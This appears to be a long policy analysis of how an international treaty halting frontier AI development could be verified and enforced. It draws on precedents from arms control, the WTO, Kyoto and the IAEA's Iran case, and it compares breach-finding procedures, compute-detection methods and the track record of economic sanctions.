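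The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those that officials knew about or suspected. Japan didn't need to cheat to escape the main limits. It gave two years' notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. A compute treaty could have similar detection problems, because large data centres are easy enough to count but the training runs inside them are much harder to measure.

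Violations of the Biological Weapons Convention were even harder to detect. A laboratory making weapons looks much like one making vaccines, and the convention provides no inspectors to tell them apart. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, but no penalty followed. In 2001, as Wan and colleagues note, major powers blocked a protocol that would have added verification.

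This is the most worrying precedent for AI among the seven treaties. A programme of that size stayed largely hidden for about 15 years in a country that Western intelligence agencies watched more closely than any other. AI training leaves larger traces, but other states might have only months to notice them.

The 1997 landmine ban is the best case for a treaty without penalties. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, although the treaty threatens no sanction for keeping them. Campaigners had made the weapon disreputable, and most members had little military use for it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue from a wider set of cases that arms control depends partly on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness. Mines have gained military value for states bordering Russia, which never joined the ban and has laid mines across Ukraine. In 2025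 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, which the treaty allows after six months.

The related ban on cluster munitions has a similar weakness. Wan and colleagues credit it with damaging the reputations of those who use the weapons. It has 111 member states, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined, and both Russia and Ukraine have openly used cluster munitions. Stigma seems to work best on states that have little interest in the weapon.

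### Treaties with penalties

A treaty's penalties are of little use if the people who must approve them can't agree. The Chemical Weapons Convention has far better checks than the Biological Weapons Convention, with inspectors from a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its members have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

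Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, if a member breaks the rules and won't put things right, the other members can restrict or suspend its rights, recommend collective measures, and take the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. They can't order sanctions themselves, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) identifies this dependence on the Security Council as a source of deadlock, with Syria as the example.

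Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack had killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the Syrian government. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. The convention's members did not suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW until April 2021, when they voted 87 to 15 to do so. When rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, Syria still had not fully accounted for its chemical weapons. The threat of air strikes had got most of the stockpile out of the country, but there is little sign that the suspension changed anything.

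The Kyoto Protocol's penalty was automatic in principle. A country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period, so a country that overshot by 100 million tonnes would have to make up 130 million. It also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance and lost the right to sell emission permits. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to an average of 6% below their 1990 level over 2008 to 2012, but they rose. In December 2011 its government announced that it was leaving, having estimated that compliance would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could apply the penalty.

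The penalty would have been flawed even if Canada had stayed. It was to be deducted from a future allowance that the countries had yet to negotiate, so a country expecting to be punished could hold out for a larger allowance to offset the penalty.

Penalties have worked best in trade. If a WTO member loses a case and keeps breaking the rules, the country that brought the case can get permission to raise tariffs against it. Such tariffs suit the punishing country more than most sanctions do, because its own manufacturers often welcome protection from foreign rivals. In December 2003 the United States dropped its tariffs on imported steel days before the European Union was due to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American goods.

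A rich country can also pay to keep breaking a treaty's rules. After Brazil won a long WTO case over American cotton subsidies and gained the right to retaliate, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay about $147 million a year to Brazil's cotton industry while most of the subsidies continued. WTO rules contribute to this problem by limiting retaliation to the harm the complainant suffers. Retaliation on that scale may be fair, as Downs and colleagues point out, but it won't stop a government that gains more from a violation than its victim loses.

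The system's weakest part was its appeals court. New judges need the consent of every member, and the United States, which accused the court of exceeding its powers, blocked appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear cases. Since then, a government that loses before a lower panel has been able to stall the ruling by appealing to a court that can't sit. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute in 2020, but it binds only those that join it. The most successful enforcement system of the seven therefore lost much of its force, though none of its penalties were repealed. An AI treaty that let one member block the appointment of inspectors or judges would be open to the same tactic.

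### Help or punishment

Scholars of international law have argued since the 1990s about whether cases like these call for more enforcement or less. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues for less, on the grounds that states are generally inclined to keep their treaties. A state can refuse to sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and long negotiations within and between governments tend to produce terms it can accept. Once it has signed, officials follow the rule by routine because they don't have time to keep reconsidering whether to comply.

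Chayes and Chayes argue that states that fall short of a treaty usually haven't decided to cheat. The treaty's wording may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or economic and social conditions may have changed. Punishing such a state makes little sense on this view. Sanctions are also expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so governments rarely use them. Chayes and Chayes would rather settle disputes over meaning, give technical and financial help, and make states' conduct more visible. Visibility can deter deliberate cheating even without a penalty, because a state that expects to be discovered expects to gain less.

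The managerial school starts from an assumption that its founders admit nobody can prove. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also accept that a treaty can fail even when states comply with it. Members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

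Downs and colleagues, the best-known critics from what is often called the enforcement school, accept that compliance is high but dispute the reason. In their view, states may keep their treaties because they avoid signing difficult ones. They compare the managerial argument to that of a school board member who notices that orchestras make few mistakes after a 75% cut in rehearsals and decides that rehearsals are useless, without checking whether the orchestras switched to easier music.

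The 1996 paper "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. It argues that most treaties are shallow and so need little enforcement. SALT II, a US-Soviet nuclear agreement from 1979, left room for the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70%, close to what both sides had planned anyway. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol.

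A model of tariff cuts shows why more demanding treaties are harder to enforce. Without an agreement, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100%. If they agree to a 5% cut, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter both from cheating. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the retaliation has to last longer. The deepest cut that even endless retaliation can sustain is about 37%. That figure depends on the model's assumed payoffs and on a government that values the next period at 95% of this one. But the model implies that the threat to stop cooperating, however long it lasts, may never be enough to enforce a sufficiently demanding treaty.

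The history of trade rules gives some support to the argument by Downs and colleagues that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, the accused country could block a ruling against itself, and members had authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made authorisation to retaliate automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted those commitments without this change. The Hoffman review found that trade treaties work with or without penalty clauses, but a country can raise tariffs on a cheating partner whether or not a treaty mentions it. Downs and colleagues count such informal retaliation as enforcement, so the review's finding does not refute their argument.

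Nuclear arms control fits the argument of Downs and colleagues less well. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of weapons, and the 1991 START treaty cut American and Soviet warheads by about 40%. Neither set penalties for violations. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union was changing so fast that these cuts may not have been as deep as they look. That is plausible for 1991 but hard to prove, and it fits poorly with their own test, since one could explain away almost any successful treaty by saying that its members must have wanted it. Each superpower could also have rebuilt its missiles if the other cheated, which was a kind of penalty.

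In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues studied more than 200 environmental treaties and found little sign that monitoring and enforcement clauses deter states from joining, though specific obligations did reduce participation. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because an enforceable limit has to be specific. A cap on training FLOP may deter more governments than the sanctions attached to it.

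### Which account fits a halt to frontier AI

The managerial account would fit much of the daily work of an AI treaty. Some governments drawing up the MIRI draft's register of chip clusters would miss a few in university basements, and others would argue over whether two linked buildings count as one cluster. Sanctions would be a poor response to either problem. Technical help and a quick way to settle disputes would work better.

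A developer that secretly ran 10,000 chips for months to train a frontier model would be violating a treaty deliberately, not because a clause was unclear. Chayes and Chayes also ask only that overall compliance stay at an acceptable level. That standard is sensible for pollution, where one illegal factory does limited harm, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a single successful violation could undo the benefit of everyone else's compliance.

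A halt would also be very deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, because companies and governments are spending enormous sums to build what it would forbid. Chemical weapons were easier to give up. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish disarmament research institute, notes that sarin has no civilian use, whereas a cluster of chips can train medical models. In this respect a halt would resemble Kyoto, which asked countries to restrain something their economies depended on, more than the landmine ban.

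Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between NATO members and China in which no state can physically stop another's AI development. Material penalties would then be minor, and a state's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation. The record doesn't suggest that this would be enough. The Soviet Union tried to protect its reputation by hiding its biological weapons instead of giving them up, and Canada left the Kyoto Protocol despite criticism.

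A treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would otherwise do, can change with what they fear. Finke observes that states accepted international nuclear inspections, an unprecedented intrusion at the time, because they believed nuclear war was a real and unacceptable danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at a third or more. If Washington and Beijing came to fear superintelligence in the same way, a halt would require less change from them, and they might need inspectors more than penalties. Neither government currently behaves as if it has that fear, so the enforcement school better describes a halt signed today.

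Milder agreements would need less enforcement. A duty to announce large training runs is a light burden on a state, and consultation might be enough to keep most members in line. But if such steps are meant to lead to binding limits, the argument of Downs and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about early success. Ten years of perfect reporting would be weak evidence that states would also stop their training runs.

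## From suspicion to a finding of breach

Suppose a year after the MIRI draft takes effect, American analysts notice a warehouse in western China that draws about 10 megawatts day and night. Ten thousand H100 chips would use roughly that much, and China has not declared the building. The treaty's penalties depend on a breach finding, a formal decision that a party has broken the treaty. To get that finding, the United States would have to gather evidence, put questions to China, send inspectors and win a vote. The draft gives China only days to answer and hours to open the building, but it lets China block the inspection and the vote.

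### Evidence of hidden chips

The analysts would start with China's register of chip clusters. Under the treaty text by Scher and colleagues, the register must list the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. A state must give 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips, and broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction. An undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents is a breach regardless of what it computes, so the United States would only have to prove that the chips are there.

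The warehouse is about the smallest target that satellites can reliably pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, attribute this limit to cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a 2,000-square-metre building. The chillers for 1,000 H100s look like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below, though nobody had tried to disguise the buildings. If a state hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

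Sales records provide another check. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That gap would be a reason for suspicion, but it wouldn't show who has the chips.

Electricity use is also only a clue, because smelters and chemical plants draw power around the clock too. A cheat could also spread its chips across many sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States use enough power to hide a cluster of 16 chips. If 130 of them belonged to a secret network that needed two years to train a model, inspectors choosing sites at random would need fewer than 3,000 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The MIRI draft allows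 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If those sites were chosen at random, the chance of finding one over the two years would be about 2%. Inspectors who found a cluster would still have to show that it was working with others, because 16 chips on their own are legal. The limit of 20 inspections is workable only if intelligence agencies or informants tell inspectors where to look.

### Evidence of forbidden training and research

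Inspectors at a declared data centre know where the chips are but have to establish what the chips are being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, although it takes a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that most of the technical alternatives need years of research, but they argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access.

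Power meters are one of the more promising tools for detecting large training runs. The chips in such a run work in step, which produces a rhythm in the building's power demand. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that looks for this rhythm. It caught at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator can blur the rhythm by varying how much work the chips do in each step, and the most effective version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the meter still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

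Detection based on readings from the chips themselves seems easier to evade. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) was right 98.2% of the time overall, but only 43 to 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, and the low end of that range is worse than chance.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of checks that could back each other up. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, taps on the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could use these at short notice, but their reliability is unclear.

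Whistleblowers are a serious threat to a large secret project. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. The MIRI draft would void any contract that stops such people from reporting a violation, offer them and their families asylum, and treat retaliation as a separate breach. To limit this risk, a careful government would use a small, closely watched team. It would also need fewer researchers as AI systems take over more of the work, though people would still have to build, wire and guard the data centre.

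*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check a ban on research, including resident auditors, automated review of a company's code, and search warrants from an international judge. But about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A case that a government had breached the research ban would therefore rely mostly on testimony and documents, which the government could dispute more easily than a room full of chips.

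### Questions, inspectors and a vote

The United States would open the case by notifying China of its concern about the warehouse. It would also inform the Executive Council, which governs the treaty, and the Coalition Technical Body, whose specialists collect declarations and coordinate monitoring. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply. Scher and colleagues halved that because of the speed of AI development, and think even five days may be too long. If China could show that the building was a battery factory, the matter might end there.

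If the answer wasn't convincing, the United States could ask the council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council approved, China would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search any vehicle that left. The operators could wipe their computers before the inspectors entered, but they would struggle to remove 10,000 chips unnoticed, so inspectors would have a better chance of proving that an illegal cluster existed than of proving what it had trained. China would also have to approve the members of the inspection team, which would give it another opportunity to stall.

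The council would then decide whether China had broken the treaty and which penalties to call for. The most severe would be "protective action", the draft's term for measures such as sabotage and military strikes.

With full cooperation, inspectors could be inside the warehouse about six days after the first message, fast enough to interrupt most dangerous training runs. But the draft sets no deadline for the council's own decisions, and its voting rule makes a decision against China very unlikely.

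### The accused can block the case

The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus. China could therefore block an inspection of its own warehouse. If inspectors got in anyway, it could still block a finding that it was in breach. The United States would have the same power, and either country could use it to shield an ally. The technical body couldn't overrule them, because each council member could veto that body's decisions.

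Few other systems give the accused this much control:

| Body | Decision | Votes needed | Can the accused block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Finding of non-compliance | Majority of votes cast; 35 members | No |
| Council of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 members object | No |
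| World Trade Organization | Adopting a ruling | Takes effect unless every member objects | No, but an appeal can stall it |
| UN Security Council | Sanctions | Nine of 15, with no veto | Only if it is a permanent member |
| MIRI draft's Executive Council | Inspection or breach finding | Consensus | Only if it sits on the council |

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Scher points out that no state has ever used its right to request such an inspection, and a good voting rule is of little use if governments are reluctant to make accusations.

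Barring the accused from voting wouldn't work in a two-member council, because the accuser would then decide alone. The council would need other members whose votes neither superpower controlled. The draft allows it to expand, but under a consensus rule every new member would gain a veto too.

The draft treaty makes the vote less important. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort through their intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. If either country had credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, it could take protective action without the council's approval. The threat of an air strike might persuade China to open the warehouse to inspectors voluntarily.

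The drawback is that the treaty's most severe penalty no longer requires a finding of breach. A government could destroy a data centre based on evidence that no other country had seen. The council is supposed to review such attacks afterwards, but a council member could veto any finding that its own attack was unjustified.

### How long a finding took with Iran

The IAEA's experience with Iran shows how slowly a case can move even when the accused has no veto. The agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. American television stations broadcast satellite pictures of them that December, and Iran agreed to an inspection (DW's *Chronology of the Iran Nuclear Standoff*, 2006). In September 2003, the United States tried to get the agency's board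 to declare Iran in non-compliance (Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Iraq War Timeline*). Two months later, the agency's director general gave the board a detailed report of Iran's breaches.

The IAEA board did not find Iran in breach until 24 September 2005. Its resolution cited the breaches "as detailed in" the November 2003 report, so the board had already had the evidence for 22 months. During that time, Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which agreed in November 2004 to suspend uranium enrichment. According to RFE/RL, Iran also got the board to describe the suspension as voluntary instead of legally binding. The board acted only after Iran restarted uranium conversion, the step before enrichment, in August 2005.

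The board adopted the finding by 22 votes to 1, with Russia and China among the 12 members that abstained. The resolution didn't say when the board would refer Iran to the UN Security Council (Kerr, *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*). Iran removed the agency's seals at Natanz in January 2006. On 4 February the board voted 27 to 3 to report the case to the Council, this time with Russian and Chinese support (Iran Watch, *IAEA*, 2006). On 23 December the Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran.

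The last column below shows how much AI development could happen during each delay. It uses the earlier estimate that 10,000 H100s need about seven and a half months for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Stage of the Iran case | Dates | Length | Runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to detailed report | August 2002 to November 2003 | 15 months | 2 |
| Report to finding | November 2003 to September 2005 | 22 months | 3 |
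| Finding to referral | September 2005 to February 2006 | 4 months | 0.6 |
| Referral to first sanctions | February to December 2006 | 11 months | 1.4 |
| Total | August 2002 to December 2006 | 52 months | About 7 |

Governments had time to wait in Iran's case. A Fox News timeline notes that a think-tank study published in the month of the finding put Iran several years away from being able to build a nuclear weapon. The negotiations also led Iran to stop enriching uranium for more than a year. An AI treaty would leave much less time for diplomacy unless the suspect's chips were switched off during the talks.

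Because the IAEA's board decides by majority rather than consensus, it can put an accusation on the record over the objections of great powers, though it can't order sanctions. In June 2024 it censured Iran by 20 votes to 2, with Russia and China voting against (USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024)).

### How much proof is enough

The MIRI draft requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection and "credible evidence" for protective action, but it sets no standard of proof for finding a breach. This matters because much of the evidence would be statistical.

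If one of 1,000 declared data centres were secretly training a forbidden model, a meter with a 96% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would probably flag it, but would also flag about ten innocent sites. Each alarm would have only a 9% chance of being right. Using a full day of data, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, which would raise that chance to nearly half, even against their best disguise. An alarm that reliable justifies a visit but would be a poor basis for sanctions.

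Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier could ask for clarification, then examine the suspicious site more intensively, and then seek access to information that is normally off limits, such as code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. Partial penalties could also deter a state from combining several ambiguous violations into a serious one.

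The temporary shutdown is especially useful for AI because it stops a training run while the parties dispute whether there was a breach. It is also fairly cheap. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, idling 10,000 of them for a week costs about $3.4 million. A shutdown could therefore require much less proof than sanctions, and sanctions less than a military strike. The MIRI draft already requires declared chips to be shut down if the technical body can't tell what they are doing. It has no similar rule for a suspicious warehouse, though the analysts who noticed the warehouse's power draw could also see it stop.

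Treaties can also make obstruction a breach. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites in North Korea, partly on the basis of intelligence from member states. North Korea refused, and the agency's board found it in non-compliance on 1 April. The agency had to prove only that North Korea had kept inspectors out, not that it had hidden plutonium. An AI treaty could likewise treat a missed five-day deadline or a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach. Under the MIRI draft, this wouldn't work against a council member such as China, which would have no duty to open the warehouse until it had itself voted for the inspection.

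### False accusations and secret evidence

States would have reasons to make accusations they didn't believe. An inspection could expose a rival's trade secrets or military computing, and a shutdown would slow its companies. The annual cap of 20 inspections limits this kind of harassment. The Chemical Weapons Convention also discourages it by letting its council consider making a state pay for an abusive inspection it requested, but the MIRI draft has no such provision. Informants might lie too, particularly for a reward, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying them only after someone has independently confirmed their reports.

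Honest mistakes may be a bigger danger, and secrecy makes them harder to catch. Intelligence agencies rarely show their evidence in full, because doing so can expose a source or reveal what their satellites can see. In early 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, relying partly on intelligence that other governments couldn't check. The IAEA was able to check one set of documents, about supposed Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger, and reported in March that they weren't authentic. American-led forces invaded about two weeks later and never found the stockpiles Washington had described.

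The MIRI draft would give the United States and China everything the technical body collects, but it doesn't promise the same to other parties, which might have to decide whether to support sanctions without seeing the evidence for them. Inspections can solve part of this problem, because inspectors can follow a secret tip and then publish what they find, such as a list of serial numbers from an undeclared building, without revealing who gave the tip.

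Some technical methods could produce evidence that rivals would both accept. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without needing a processor that both sides trust. Other tests would then have to interpret this record as evidence of how the operator used its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests first trying simpler checks on exported chips, such as video inspections and timing signals that confirm a chip's location. Governments could then learn how often these methods fail before relying on them to find a breach.

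### Two countries judging the rest

Countries outside the council would have far less protection than its two members, the United States and China. If both members agreed, inspectors could demand entry to a site in France or India within 24 hours, and the French or Indian government would have no vote. The council could invite other countries to its debates, but it could amend the treaty for everyone without their consent. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, whose governments have their own AI companies to protect.

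Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies and that a small council can act quickly. Smaller countries might also be reassured by Baker and colleagues' point that a government with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to catch China and on China to catch the United States, because each has a strong reason to look for the other's violations. This would fail if the two stopped being rivals on this issue and quietly agreed to overlook each other's violations while enforcing the rules on everyone else.

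Smaller countries have accepted unequal treaties before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. But smaller countries have a say in enforcing it. When the IAEA board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council in 2006, Ghana and Yemen each had one vote, the same as the United States.

An AI treaty could separate fact-finding from decisions about penalties. The technical body, or a panel of experts from several countries, could inspect a suspected site and publish its findings without the council's permission. The council would still control collective penalties. If inspectors found 10,000 chips in a Chinese warehouse, China could still veto those penalties, but other governments could base their own sanctions on the public finding.

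## Economic and financial sanctions

If inspectors published proof of 10,000 undeclared chips in the Chinese warehouse, other governments could respond under their own laws without waiting for the treaty's council. Most would probably start with sanctions, which are economic, financial or travel penalties on a state, company or person. The number of sanctions programmes worldwide rose from about 200 to about 600 in the decade to 2023, and they affect 27% of world trade (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, *Economic Sanctions*, 2025, quoted in Conversable Economist, *Economics of Trade Sanctions*, 2025). Scher and colleagues treat sanctions and visa bans as standard ways to press states, and expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or suppress almost any other AI developer. Sanctions are much less promising if the violator is the United States or China.

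### From visa bans to full isolation

In the United States, the president can order most sanctions alone. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat, then freeze property and ban transactions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the list of targets. The European Union can impose sanctions only if all 27 member governments agree, and the resulting regulation binds every company in the bloc. British ministers can impose sanctions under a 2018 law. Sabatini and Isard (2025) describe how hard it is for governments and companies to coordinate when each jurisdiction writes its own rules.

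| Measure, mildest first | Who carries it out | Whom in AI development it would hit |
|---|---|---|
| Visa ban | Consulates, border officials, airlines | Researchers and executives |
| Asset freeze | Banks and brokers | Laboratories, their owners, officials behind a secret project |
| Investment ban | Funds and stock exchanges | Laboratories that need foreign capital |
| Loss of payment access | Banks and payment networks | Anyone buying equipment abroad |
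| Sector ban | Exporters and cloud providers | All of a country's developers |
| Secondary sanctions | Banks and companies in third countries | Foreign lenders, landlords and resellers |
| Full isolation | All of the above, plus customs and navies | The whole economy |

Visa bans do little harm to the country that imposes them. US immigration law lets the president bar foreigners whose entry would harm the national interest. In 2020 President Trump used this power against Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to military-linked institutions, and the State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas within months. A ban on a laboratory's staff would cut them off from foreign conferences and jobs, but it would also keep them at home working for the violator. It would conflict with the MIRI draft's offer of asylum to whistleblowers unless it exempted people who want to leave permanently.

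Banks carry out an asset freeze by checking their customers and payments against the government's list and blocking any match. American rules also freeze the assets of companies at least half owned by listed people. In June 2022 the European Union froze the assets of Arkady Volozh, co-founder of the Russian search company Yandex. He resigned as chief executive, publicly condemned the invasion of Ukraine a year later, and was removed from the list in 2024. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold its Russian business and became Nebius, which rents out AI chips from data centres in the West. Many engineers left Russia over the war itself, so the freeze was only one cause, but the case shows that sanctions can help move AI talent out of a country whose government won't change its policy.

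Compute limits already appear in investment law. A US rule in force since January 2025 bars many American investments in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological. Such bans can be easy to get around. When the US Treasury blacklisted the Chinese AI company SenseTime in December 2021, the company postponed its share sale in Hong Kong, then went ahead within weeks and raised about as much as planned, with help from Chinese state-backed investors. Courts can also block these bans. In 2021 a US judge suspended an investment ban on the phone maker Xiaomi after the Pentagon offered weak evidence of military ties, including the company's spending on AI. A published finding from treaty inspectors would be much stronger evidence.

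Sanctions can also cut off a laboratory's access to international payments. A bank outside the United States usually makes dollar payments through an account at an American bank, and US regulators can order that account closed. They can also punish banks that let forbidden payments through. The French bank BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for handling transactions linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba. European governments can also act through SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,000 institutions. EU law required it to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian ones in 2022. A laboratory whose bank lost these links would struggle to pay for foreign equipment or rented computing power.

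Sector bans don't require governments to name each target. Since September 2024, the United States has barred companies from supplying Russia with IT consulting and with cloud services for business-management software. A similar ban on renting AI chips to anyone in the violating country would hit its smaller developers hardest, because a government project would have its own data centre. Companies sometimes go further than the law requires. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off services to Nayara, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court in Delhi. Published models and papers would be harder to restrict, because US emergency powers don't cover "informational materials", an exemption that judges cited in 2020 when they blocked a ban on TikTok, and because anyone can download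 an open model.

Secondary sanctions penalise third parties that keep dealing with the target. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled business for Russia's military industry. Chinese banks began delaying and refusing Russian payments, and China's exports to Russia fell the following spring. Traders turned to smaller banks and middlemen, and trade between China and Russia still reached a record of about $245 billion in 2024. Other governments resent this pressure. EU law has forbidden European companies to comply with some US sanctions since 1996, and China adopted similar rules in 2021. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, concluded that forcing allies to cooperate seldom works. Events since then suggest that secondary sanctions work better on companies than on governments. When Washington reimposed sanctions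 on Iran in 2018, European governments objected, but most large European companies left Iran.

Iraq after 1990 is the closest modern case of full isolation. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) reports that sanctions cut Iraq's national income by 48% for more than five years without making Saddam Hussein's government yield. Ordinary Iraqis bore much of the hardship. An isolated country would also keep the chips it already had and could go on training models as long as it had electricity.

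### How often sanctions work

Estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from about one case in twenty to more than half, largely because researchers count different things. Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000, splitting some to give 204 observations. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sender achieved its goal and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success. A case could therefore qualify if sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that the sender only partly achieved.

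Pape, a political scientist, rechecked the 40 successes in an earlier edition of their data. He counted a case as a success only if the target made a significant concession after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation was more credible. By his count, military force or foreign-backed coups decided 18 of the 40 cases. In eight, the target made no meaningful concession, six were ordinary commercial disputes, and three were unclear. That left five successes, three of which he considered trivial, such as Canada's decision not to move its embassy in Israel.

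*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers a much wider range of cases. Of its 1,412 cases, nearly half are trade disputes, and in 567 a government threatened sanctions but never imposed them. From 2009 to 2016, a separate project involving more than 50 scholars and officials studied only targeted UN sanctions (Global Governance Centre's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*). Biersteker and Bergeijk report its results by purpose.

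| Study | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | Goal at least partly met, with a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | Significant concession with no better explanation | 6% of 85 valid cases |
| Morgan and colleagues | Target gave in, partly or fully | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues | The same, plus negotiated settlements | 41% |
| Biersteker and Bergeijk | UN sanctions changed the target's behaviour | 10% |
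| Biersteker and Bergeijk | UN sanctions constrained the target or sent a signal | 27% |

Morgan and colleagues' broader success rate rises to 56% if they leave out cases with no known outcome. A commentary from CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, put the academic consensus on success rates at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions and 20% for most targeted ones.

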